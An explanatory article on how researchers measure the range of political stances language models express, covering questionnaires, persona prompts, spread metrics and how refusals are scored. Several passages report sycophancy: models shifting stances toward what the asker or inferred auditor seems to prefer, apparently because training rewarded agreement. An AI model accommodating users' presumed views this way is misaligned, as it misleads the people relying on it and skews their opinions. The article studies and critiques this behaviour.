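# Measuring the viewpoint diversity of language models and separating it from prompt-following

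## What viewpoint diversity is and why a wide spread can mean different things

Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions a large language model takes when answering contested political and moral questions. Many people now ask models such questions, and the answers vary with the model, the topic and how the question is asked. Researchers measure viewpoint diversity to learn whether a single model can represent people who disagree, and how easily an instruction can change the political positions it expresses.

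Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven commercial models a questionnaire of 70 political statements. In one condition, each model was told to answer as a hardline authoritarian who sees human nature as dangerous and order as sacred. In another, it was told to answer as a radical libertarian. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the authoritarian instructions lowered the models' average score from about 56 to about 6, and the libertarian instructions raised it by about 29 points.

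Two explanations fit this result. The models may command a wide range of political views, or they may produce whatever position the prompt seems to call for because training rewarded agreement. In the second case, as Bućan and colleagues put it, the spread measures "not pluralism but compliance". Much of the work on viewpoint diversity tries to tell these explanations apart, and it depends on a few terms.

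### The parts of a measurement

A stance is the position an answer takes on a contested question, which can be for, against, neutral or mixed. The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It usually includes a system prompt, which UVA Research Computing's glossary defines as a hidden prompt that sets the rules of behaviour for a whole conversation. The companies that build products on a model normally write the system prompt, and users seldom see it. A persona is a description of someone the model is to answer as, and it can appear anywhere in the prompt. The personas in the authoritarian and libertarian case were 70 to 250 words long and replaced the default system prompt.

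The baseline is the set of answers a model gives without a persona or political cue. Every measure of how far a model's answers move starts from it, but the baseline is not entirely free of context. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, uses two baselines, one with no role and one with the common role of a "helpful assistant". Even a plain question can hint at who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) had models guess which answer the person behind a plain prompt would prefer, and they picked one typical of Democrats 75% of the time.

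Chance also adds to the spread. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Repeated answers are nearly the same at low temperatures and vary more at high ones. Two runs of the same question can therefore end in different stances. The spread that remains when nothing relevant to the stance has changed is the noise floor, and evaluators can attribute a difference to a persona only if it exceeds that floor. Evaluators used to lower the temperature to reduce this noise, but they cannot always do so now. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. The only way to find the noise floor of such a model is to ask it the same question many times.

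A model's range of positions comes from its training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Anthropic's developer glossary describes the result as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training then adjusts the model towards answers that developers and human raters prefer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how the two stages fit together. Predicting text by millions of writers requires modelling the people in it, so pre-training yields a program that can simulate many characters. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally meet. On this account, the baseline describes the Assistant, and persona answers describe other characters that the underlying model can still produce. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is.

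Post-training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and how a study records refusals affects the spread it measures. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) recorded both refusals and balanced answers as "neutral", which makes a model that often declines to answer appear centrist. Bućan and colleagues treated refusals as missing, which only reduces the number of data points for such a model.

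### Four kinds of spread

A model may take different stances when asked the same question twenty times (spread over repeated answers), or set out several positions in a single answer (spread within one answer). It may also lean left on one topic and right on another (spread across topics), or change its stance when its instructions change (spread across instructions). Anyone who claims that a model has diverse viewpoints has to specify which kind of spread they mean, because a model can score high on one kind and zero on another.

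Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, caught two of them moving in opposite directions. They took 434 short questions on controversial topics, each answerable with yes or no, and compared a small version of Meta's Llama 2 before and after post-training. Each version answered every question five times, and another model, GPT-4, sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Their measure of spread over the five answers was entropy:

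H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. Five answers in the same category give an entropy of 0, while three "yes" and two "no" give about 0.97. Before post-training, the model mostly answered yes or no, and its stance often changed between runs. Afterwards, far more answers fell under "both" and the five runs agreed much more closely, so entropy dropped. But five answers of "both" also have an entropy of 0, even though each presents two sides. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412 after post-training.

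Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly gathered the useful content of several short answers into one long answer. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. They judged whether anything valuable was lost by having GPT-4 grade how helpful the missing content was, so a viewpoint that GPT-4 found unhelpful would not have counted as a loss. The model they studied was also small and is now several generations old.

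Measuring the spread of views within one answer requires a list of views to compare it with. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct viewpoints. An answer that reflects only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position covers two of the six, for a score of 0.33. Since about two thirds of the participants hold those two views, the same answer scores about 0.66 if each view is weighted by its share of participants. A neutral tone does not guarantee a good score on either measure, because a generic centrist answer can strike readers as fair and still leave out every minority position.

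An average can hide spread across topics. A model that is firmly left-wing on five issues and just as firmly right-wing on five others has a mean position in the centre, the same as a model with no view on any of the ten. Political scientists have long debated which of these patterns describes moderate voters, and the same question arises for models with moderate scores.

Spread across instructions might only reflect random variation between runs. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, separated the two using 100 open-ended questions and seven models. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 barely increased the diversity of opinions, but giving the model a different one-sentence persona for each of twenty answers, such as an elementary school teacher, increased it on all seven models. Yao measured how much the opinions differed in meaning, so the finding is about the range of what the models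 brought up, and not directly about whether they were for or against something.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Spread alone is not a sufficient target, because a model that picked its stance by coin toss would have a wide spread. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides targets by defining three ways a model could represent diverse values. Many later papers use its terms.

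Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The model M is Overton-pluralistic if its output contains or synthesises the whole window, M(x) = W(x). However, someone has to decide which answers belong in the window, and a poor choice produces false balance.

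Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer from a requested perspective. Given a question x and an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, the model's answer M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a. The difficulty is deciding which attributes to allow. Broad attributes can also lead to caricature, since an answer "as a conservative" can hide the disagreements among conservatives.

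A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as members of a chosen population are. If 60% of a country's adults favour a policy, about 60% of the model's sampled answers should favour it. This standard requires choosing a population, which is awkward for a product with users everywhere, and a model that meets it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

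These standards correspond to three of the four kinds of spread. Overton pluralism corresponds to spread within one answer, steerable pluralism to spread across instructions, and distributional pluralism to spread over repeated answers. The standards can conflict. For example, a model that presents both sides every time cannot match a population in which most people hold one side. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three.

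They also suspected that post-training reduces distributional pluralism. To test this, they compared models' answers with survey respondents' answers using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.37 before post-training to 0.53 after it, and nearly all their other comparisons also showed an increase. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) still describes model output in general as repetitive within each model and highly similar across model families. A reasonable first expectation is therefore that a current assistant has a narrow default spread, meaning that its stances vary little when nobody asks for variety or supplies a persona.

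How strict steerable pluralism is depends on the word "faithfully" in its definition. Sorensen and colleagues require only that the answer be consistent with the attribute or follow from it, so a model that skilfully follows instructions qualifies. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that apply an organisation's decision policies, reads the word more strictly and says the model should adopt the policy, not just imitate its outputs. The practical reason it gives is that, in one domain, models reached similar accuracy in their final decisions even though their decision processes matched the policy to very different degrees. An evaluator who saw only the decisions would have missed that difference.

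### Range and compliance

Compliance and range are compatible diagnoses, so evidence for one does not count against the other. A model that complies with an instruction to answer as a libertarian must be able to produce libertarian stances. Lake and colleagues state the general principle that if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the capacity exists in the model. Dispersion under instruction, the average distance between a model's instructed positions and its baseline, is therefore evidence about reachable range, the set of positions that instructions can bring a model to express.

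A model can have a wide range of viewpoints without being good at following instructions. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that pretrained models were better at steering to varied judgements than their post-trained versions, although the pretrained models followed instructions poorly. A model whose answers shift only slightly under a persona prompt may therefore still have a wide range that a different method could elicit.

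A successful persona is weaker evidence of a model's range when the prompt already contains much of the answer. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, steer a model by listing principles in the system prompt and then asking whether it would endorse a related statement. One example lists the importance of being organised and thorough, then asks about taking a haphazard approach to tasks. The model needs little more than reading comprehension to answer correctly. A bare label such as "libertarian" requires more, because the model has to work out what a libertarian would think about each item. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) deliberately varies how much the prompt spells out, using personas that range from a short ideological label to several sentences of economic and social principles. It treats the results strictly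 as a measure of "steerability and role-following".

A model's "real" range of viewpoints can be defined by its behaviour alone. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology as a relatively stable pattern of expressed positions that fits into the same political spaces as the positions of human actors, and it makes no claim about inner beliefs. It treats a model as a family of response distributions, one for each role and set of instructions. To draw the main distinctions from this description, let P(s | q, c) be the probability that a model takes stance s on question q in context c, and let c₀ be the baseline context.

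- Default spread is the breadth of P(s | q, c₀), with the context held at the baseline.
- Reachable range is the set of stances that become likely under at least one instruction c. A study has to say how likely is likely enough, since random sampling will produce almost any stance occasionally.
- A stance persists if it remains the most likely one across a range of contexts that do not ask for a different one.

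None of these three quantities determines the others. For example, model A might support a wealth tax all twenty times it is asked at baseline but oppose it every time under a conservative persona. Model B might support the tax ten times and oppose it ten times, with or without a persona. A then has no default spread but a reachable range that includes both sides, while B has as much default spread as a two-sided question allows but does not move from its baseline. An audit that reported only dispersion from the baseline would rank A as diverse and B as uniform, even though users who asked the question without a persona would get one stance from A and two from B.

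Such an audit would not show whether model A keeps supporting the tax in ordinary use either. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using two system prompts to test whether a model's endorsements are stable or malleable. One makes the model "a staunch defender of individual rights and personal freedoms", and the other makes it a defender of government authority and social control. A large gap between the two conditions would show that the model follows such prompts. It would be poor evidence that the model lacks a stance of its own, because each prompt assigned it a side. Nor would the gap show how the model responds when a user rewords the question or argues back without giving it a role to play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a model's default character can drift in certain kinds of natural conversation as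 well as under deliberate prompting.

A narrow spread also needs careful interpretation. Any finite set of prompts gives only a lower bound on the range of views a model can be prompted to express, since an untried wording might have produced views outside the observed range. Answers that barely change across prompts may reflect principled consistency or, as Bućan and colleagues point out, a rigid refusal to engage.

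*Framing the Narrative* (2026) observes that some studies discuss adaptation to context as steerability and others as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they appear to want to hear. The useful distinction is between compliance, in which a model changes its stance because the prompt tells it to, and accommodation, in which it shifts towards the asker's supposed views without being told to.

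Whether a wide range of reachable viewpoints helps users depends on who writes the instructions. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that cannot be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who do not share it. Those people benefit from a wide range. But the same range lets whoever controls the system prompt, such as a company, choose a political default that users can neither see nor contest. Bućan and colleagues regard this as a concentration of authority in the instruction layer. The instructions can also influence users' views. In a randomised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models instructed to argue one side of an issue shifted voters' attitudes by more than ten percentage points relative to unsteered models, which had no detectable effect.

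## Measuring spread with questionnaires

Most measurements of a model's political spread use questionnaires written for people. The evaluator chooses the questions, sets the answer format, scores each answer, combines the scores into a position and computes how far apart a set of positions is. Any of these steps can make the measured spread larger or smaller than the model's actual spread.

### From answers to a position

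The most common questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz launched in 2001. Respondents rate 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, each running from −10 to +10. The economic axis goes from left to right and the social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

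*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a typical way to give the test to a model. The researchers showed the model each statement with the four answers as lettered options, once with the agreeing answers first and once with the disagreeing answers first. They averaged the probability the model gave each answer across the two orders and kept the most probable one. They then entered the 62 answers on the test's website, which returned a single point on the map.

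Reversing the order of the answer options guards against models that choose by position. Aldahoul and colleagues gave survey questions to a version of Mistral Nemo that had no post-training. It answered "support" to every question when that option came first, and "oppose" to every question when the order was reversed. Averaging the results from the two orders cancels this bias, but it also puts the model in the middle of the scale. Random answers average to the middle too, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns against reading a position near the centre as evidence of moderate views.

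Keeping only the most probable answer discards the spread over repeated answers. A model that agrees with a statement 51% of the time gets the same score as one that always agrees. *Navigating the digital spectrum* avoids this by computing an average position and a variance directly from the answer probabilities. If a provider does not reveal these probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them by asking each question many times.

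### What each instrument allows

The main instruments differ in what an evaluator can compare a model with:

| Instrument | Format | What it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | 62 statements, four answers | Comparison with many earlier studies | The centre is not the average of any population |
| 8values | 70 statements, five answers | Four separate scores | The neutral answer is ambiguous |
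| Pew survey items | Multiple choice | Comparison with real Democrats and Republicans | Tied to one country and the date of the survey |
| Voting-advice questions | Concrete policy proposals | Comparison with real parties, issue by issue | Tied to one election |
| Roll-call votes | Yes, no or abstain | Comparison with individual legislators | The political direction of a bill is often unclear |

The Political Compass Test has the longest record of use with models, but its validity is in doubt. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) started from the idea that further training should change a model's politics, just as new information can change a person's. After training several models on eight datasets and running about 3,000 tests, the researchers found that the type of dataset had no significant effect on the results. The test may be insensitive to real changes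 in a model's answers, or the datasets may have had too little political content to cause any.

8values is another free online quiz. It adds a neutral option and reports four scores from 0 to 100, including the authority–liberty score, which shifted a lot in the models that Bućan and colleagues instructed. The four scores let an evaluator see a shift on one dimension, such as nationalism, that a two-axis map would merge with others.

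Survey items from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, come with the answers of real respondents. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* used 1,540 of these items to measure whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. With this comparison, researchers don't have to decide which answers count as left or right. But the respondents answered between 2017 and 2021, so their answers may be out of date on some issues.

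Voting-advice questionnaires help voters find the party closest to their views. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) collected 239 statements from seven European countries, together with the parties' own answers, and labelled 193 of them by policy issue. Comparing a model's answers with the parties' shows which parties it agrees with, and the labels show where it stands on each issue. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) used a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, with the answers of 184 elected members of parliament as a benchmark, and also gave the same models real referendum questions. Models that looked progressive on the questionnaire looked centrist on the referendums. The study dropped eight budget questions because their format did not suit the analysis, which narrowed the measurement by removing some of the items on which left and right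 differ most.

Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Some models' political ranking differed between the three tasks. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while the reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. The researchers also told the models to act as legislators on the bills and as voters on the survey, so the questions may not be the only cause of these differences.

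### How agreement, weights and refusals distort the score

Many people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, and *Framing the Narrative* notes that language models do it too. On the Political Compass Test, this habit has a political direction. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* counted 36 statements on which agreement is the right-wing or authoritarian answer, 20 on which it is the left-wing or libertarian answer, and 6 with no clear political content. Suppose that "agree" earns +1 on a right-coded statement, −1 on a left-coded one and 0 on the rest. A model that agrees with everything then scores

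(36 − 20) / 62 ≈ +0.26

on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), without having any political view. "Strongly agree" counts double, so a model that always chose it would score about +0.52. Nearly all of this comes from the social statements, of which 25 are right-coded and 10 left-coded. The economic statements are almost balanced, at 11 to 10. A habit of agreeing therefore makes a model look authoritarian much more than it makes it look economically right-wing.

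The same tendency to agree can push the score the other way on another instrument. Ceron and colleagues scored an imaginary respondent that agreed with every voting-advice statement, and it matched left-wing and centrist parties better than right-wing ones. They therefore analysed the models' "agree" and "disagree" answers separately. An evaluator can score an always-agreeing respondent on any questionnaire before testing a model. If a model agrees more often under some personas than others, the difference will look like political variety.

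The weights of the questions are another source of distortion. The Political Compass Test does not publish its scoring rule, so *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. In this reconstruction, 18 statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis. The remaining statement, about restricting multinational monopolies, counts towards neither. "Astrology accurately explains many things" affects the result, even though it is one of the six statements without clear political content.

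Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the result by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points for a social answer. Random answering therefore produces more variance on the economic axis (3.91) than on the social axis (1.54). With these variances, a model that repeatedly answered at random would land an average of about 2 points from the centre. Random answers can look like a wide range of views, so any spread measured on this map needs comparing with that distance.

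Refusals cause a different problem, because the measured spread depends on how the evaluator scores them. Suppose a model gives a right-wing answer (+1) to four questions and refuses six. If the evaluator treats the refusals as missing, the average is 1 and the variance is 0. If the evaluator scores them as neutral (0), the average falls to 0.4 and the variance rises to 0.24, so the model appears both more moderate and more varied. Scoring refusals as neutral can also lower the variance. For a model that gives two right-wing answers, two left-wing answers (−1) and six refusals, it falls from 1 to 0.4.

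Offering a neutral option does not solve this. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reviews research on human surveys in which people chose the middle answer because they held a moderate view, were undecided or did not want to reveal their opinion. A middle option made questions more valid on topics where many people are neutral, and less valid on polarising ones. A separate "I choose not to answer" option would at least distinguish a refusal from a moderate view.

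Leaving out refused questions can remove the most sensitive ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey, excluded every question that at least one model refused completely. The excluded questions included one asking respondents to place themselves on a left–right scale and one about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Human respondents also left these two questions unanswered more often than any others.

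*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) handles refusals more carefully. It reports the refusal rate separately and leaves refusals out of the main scores. It then repeats the analysis with every refusal scored at the midpoint of the scale, and again with each refusal scored at whichever end most weakens the finding. A finding that holds in all three versions does not depend on how the evaluator interprets refusals. However, the study's refusal rate includes answers that present both sides without choosing one, which others would classify as mixed stances.

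### Forced choice and open answers

Early studies usually forced models to choose. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues removed this pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a usable answer. Even the most compliant of their ten models, an early Mistral, failed to give one on about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 unusable answers they sampled, 63 argued both sides, which the forced format had not allowed, and only 6 were refusals.

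Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about each statement in open text, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in open text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. Either a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements or a tendency to disagree in open text would explain this.

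The open answers also looked more libertarian, which may be partly due to the balance of the questions. Disagreeing is the more libertarian answer to 25 of the 35 social statements, so changing "agree" to "disagree" on a randomly chosen one has a 71% chance of moving the model towards the libertarian end. Of the changes that affected the social axis, 69% of Mistral's and 85% of GPT-3.5's were in that direction.

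Later work agrees that the format matters but disagrees on how. According to *GYROval* (2026), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' multiple-choice answers were close to random once corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural patterns became stronger in open answers, whereas Moore and colleagues found the two formats fairly consistent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that models' positions on the map change when they reason in free text before choosing. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) adds that a model may recognise a closed question as a test item and therefore answer differently.

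Evaluators therefore can't use the reversal on about a third of the statements, which was observed in two old models, to correct results from other models. Forced choice remains attractive because it is practical to repeat millions of times. Its results support claims about how a model answers questionnaires, but claims about ordinary use also need evidence from open answers.

### Dispersion, displacement and coverage

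Suppose that a model completes a questionnaire n times, each time under a different persona, and that persona j leads to the position (xⱼ, yⱼ). Let (cₓ, cᵧ) be the centre of these positions, meaning their average, and let (bₓ, bᵧ) be the baseline. Three formulas describe the result:

- Dispersion is the average distance from the centre: d = (1/n) Σⱼ √((xⱼ − cₓ)² + (yⱼ − cᵧ)²).
- Displacement is the distance between the centre and the baseline: D = √((cₓ − bₓ)² + (cᵧ − bᵧ)²).
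- Coverage is m/M, where M is the number of cells in a grid laid over the map and m is the number of cells that contain at least one position.

Suppose a model's baseline is (0, 0). If four personas all move it to (2, 0), the displacement is 2 and the dispersion is 0. If each moves it to a different point, (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), the displacement is 0 and the dispersion is 2. Some studies instead define dispersion as the average distance from the baseline, which is 2 in both cases and so cannot distinguish a shift in one direction from a spread in all directions. Displacement does not show whether the model reached the position an instruction asked for.

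Coverage depends on the size of the grid cells and the number of personas. Adding personas can raise coverage but never lower it, and a single unusual persona is enough to fill a cell. Coverage figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same grid and number of personas.

### Seven models and 200,000 personas

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) applied these measures on a large scale. The researchers had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 personas, drawn from a collection of synthetic descriptions of people's jobs, backgrounds and interests. One persona is a Sri Lankan national-level athletics coach. The researchers added no political labels in this experiment, so a model had to infer a persona's politics from the description. The number before "B" in each model's name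 is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

| Model | Dispersion | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.759 | 14% |
| Zephyr-7B | 1.234 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.572 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.523 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.283 | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.375 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.445 | 49% |

All three large models covered more of the map than any small model. Dispersion gave a different ranking. Mistral-7B had the highest dispersion but covered about half as much of the map as Llama-3.1-70B. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model had higher coverage but slightly lower dispersion than the smaller one.

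This can happen when most personas stay close together, which keeps the average distance low, while a few land far away and fill new cells. Bernardelle and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. When the researchers varied the order of the answers, excess kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution lies in its extremes, averaged about 12 on the social axis for Llama-3.1-70B and about 2 for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-70B also reached about half of the right-authoritarian quarter of the map, compared with 7% for Mistral-7B.

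Coverage is therefore the better measure of reachable range, because it records positions that only a few personas produce, while dispersion better measures how much answers differ between typical personas. Neither shows that the model has understood the personas. Random answers would give a dispersion of about 2, which is higher than all seven figures, so a high dispersion could simply reflect erratic answering.

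The direction of the shifts is stronger evidence. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the personas into 15 themes and compared the groups' positions. Business personas moved to the economic right of a model's average and history personas to the left, while personas with overtly political descriptions moved further out, into opposite corners. The differences were largest on a limited set of statements, many about economic regulation or whether things such as drinking water and land should be for sale. Random answering would not produce this pattern, but stereotypes about occupations or explicit cues in the descriptions could. The collection includes personas such as "a socialist historian from Oxford, England".

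The link with model size is also uncertain. Only two model families in the study include both a small and a large model, and the larger versions may have received different post-training. A smaller test with 20,000 personas from another collection again found a wider spread for the larger models. But all seven models are several generations old, and the personas do not represent any real population, so the percentages do not measure how often real users would encounter each view.

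### Spread across topics

Every position on the map is an average over many questions, so measuring spread across topics requires the separate scores. Suppose one model scores +1, −1, +1 and −1 on four topics, where +1 is a firm conservative stance and −1 a firm liberal one, and another scores 0 on all four. Both average 0, but the variance is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Someone who asks about the first topic gets a firmly conservative answer from the first model and a neutral one from the second.

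Aldahoul and colleagues used this variance to compare 41 of the 43 models in their study with voters. They coded each answer to the 46 survey questions as +1 if it was conservative and −1 if it was liberal, then computed the variance of each respondent's answers. A respondent who always takes the same side scores 0, and one who splits evenly scores 1. The median voter scored 0.79, people who identified as strong Democrats or strong Republicans averaged 0.61, and the models averaged 0.60. On this measure, the models resemble strong partisans, although the paper's introduction likens most of them to the median voter.

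The measure reveals less about topics than it seems to. When every answer is either +1 or −1, the variance V depends only on the average answer s:

V = 1 − s²

A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers are on one side, and a variance of 0.79 means about 73%. The variance does not show whether the minority answers are concentrated in particular topics. For example, one model might give two conservative answers on policing and two liberal ones on health care, while another gives one conservative and one liberal answer on each topic. Both have a variance of 1, but only the first leans a different way on each topic. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to average the answers within each topic and compare the averages.

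The formula also affects one of Aldahoul and colleagues' findings about post-training. They compared three models before and after it and found that the earlier versions were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, whereas the later ones resembled strong partisans. They also found that post-training moved all three models to the left. A model that starts near an even split and moves to one side must become less inconsistent on this measure, so the drop in variance is not separate evidence that post-training made the models' views more coherent.

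Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each model on eight issues, which more directly tests their claim that moderate averages come from strong positions cancelling out. The results offer limited support for it. Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Such clear reversals were uncommon. About half of all the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Each issue score is also based on fewer than six questions on average.

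Ceron and colleagues found a similar mixture on European policy questions. They counted only statements on which a model kept the same stance across repeated runs and changes of wording. The larger models favoured environmental protection and a bigger welfare state, but also law-and-order policies usually associated with the right. They showed no clear preference on migration. A score near zero on an issue could mean the answers were balanced or too few were reliable, so the researchers marked the issues with fewer than six reliable statements.

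A moderate average can hide opposing stances in open conversation too. Aldahoul and colleagues put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five other models and used three language models to classify the replies. Grok 4.1 Fast's replies were 20% liberal and 13% conservative, compared with 13% and 6.5% for the original ChatGPT answers. The gap between the two shares was similar for both models, at 6 to 7 percentage points, although far more of Grok's replies took a side. Grok's replies leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. The three models' classifications agreed only modestly, so small differences in these shares mean little.

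The comparison with politicians gave a different result, with the models varying more. Members of Congress had a median variance of 0.19 and Supreme Court justices 0.30, whereas the models scored 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on court cases. The coding differed slightly between the groups. A politician's vote counted as +1 if it followed the majority of their own party or bloc, while a model's vote counted as +1 if it matched the Republican majority and −1 if it matched the Democratic one.

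Aldahoul and colleagues describe the models as splitting about evenly between the parties, which is true of the court cases, but a variance of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. The researchers suggest that the models' votes scatter because the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, much of this spread arises because the models have trouble telling what a vote means politically, and it is weak evidence that they hold mixed views.

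### Comparing a model with a population

Another way to judge a model's spread is to divide it by the spread of human answers to the same question. The variance ratio is

VR = σ_model / σ_human

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Despite its name, it compares standard deviations, so a ratio of 0.85 means that the model's variance is about 72% of the human variance. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's.

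*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this ratio to test how well models can simulate respondents to a Taiwanese election survey. For each respondent, the model received demographic details, the person's answers to 28 questions and the overall distribution of answers in the population. It then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions. About 600 respondents had usable data for each question.

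The average ratio was 0.85 for gpt-oss, 0.84 for Qwen3.5 and 0.67 for Gemma 3. It was 0.72 for a random forest, a standard statistical method trained on other respondents' answers. Narrow spread therefore also occurs with methods other than language models. Any method that predicts individual answers from limited information tends to favour common answers over rare ones.

The ratios behind these averages vary widely between questions. The three models had ratios between 0.32 and 0.46 when asked whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good for the country. Two of them had ratios above 1 when asked whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. Yet the models predicted the exact answer to the Taiwan question only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest. A model can therefore reproduce the amount of disagreement in a population while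 assigning the wrong views to the people in it.

The human spread in this ratio is the variation between people on one question, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues measured the variation between one respondent's answers to many questions. Either can be large when the other is zero. If half of a population answers +1 to every question and the other half answers −1, each person's answers have a variance of 0, but the answers to each question have a variance of 1. If everyone instead answers +1, −1, +1 and −1 to the same four questions, each person's answers have a variance of 1, but the answers to each question have a variance of 0.

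The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. A population is the right comparison for testing distributional pluralism, or for a model that simulates many respondents. A claim that a model's views are as mixed as a typical voter's requires a comparison with individual voters. A model that gives the same answer twenty times lacks the spread of a population, but so would a single person with a settled opinion. Ku and colleagues gave their models a different person's profile in every prompt, so their ratios are not evidence about default spread.

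## Measuring spread in free text

People seldom ask a language model to rate a statement on a four-point scale. They ask it for an essay on gun control, a social media post about rents or advice on how to vote. The political content of the reply lies in which arguments it includes and how much room each one gets, so an evaluator has to turn the text into data before computing anything. The usual procedure has five steps:

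1. Write prompts that resemble real requests, and combine every issue with many of them.
2. Collect enough answers on each issue to see how they vary.
3. Give each answer a stance label, or extract the separate opinions it contains.
4. Compute a number for the diversity of the labels or opinions.
5. Have people judge a sample of the same answers, and compare their judgements with the automatic ones.

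Stance labels show whether a model's answers take different sides on an issue, while extracted opinions show how many different points the answers make.

### Labelling the stance of each answer

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They filtered and grouped the messages to find 212 political issues, such as the legalisation of marijuana. Annotators turned real writing requests into 3,916 templates by replacing the issue with a placeholder and removing any wording that was tied to it or favoured a side. They kept the users' spelling mistakes. The templates ask for essays, stories, scripts and, in one case, "a very bad and chaotic rap". Each issue has a neutral form ("capitalism"), a positive form ("capitalism being good") and a negative form ("capitalism being bad"). These combine with the templates into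 about 2.5 million prompts, of which the researchers used 636,000.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B then gave each answer one of six labels: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or refusal. To check it, two researchers labelled 500 answers by hand and disagreed on 14. The model scored 0.77 against the human labels on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. In most of its errors, the model confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook one side for the other.

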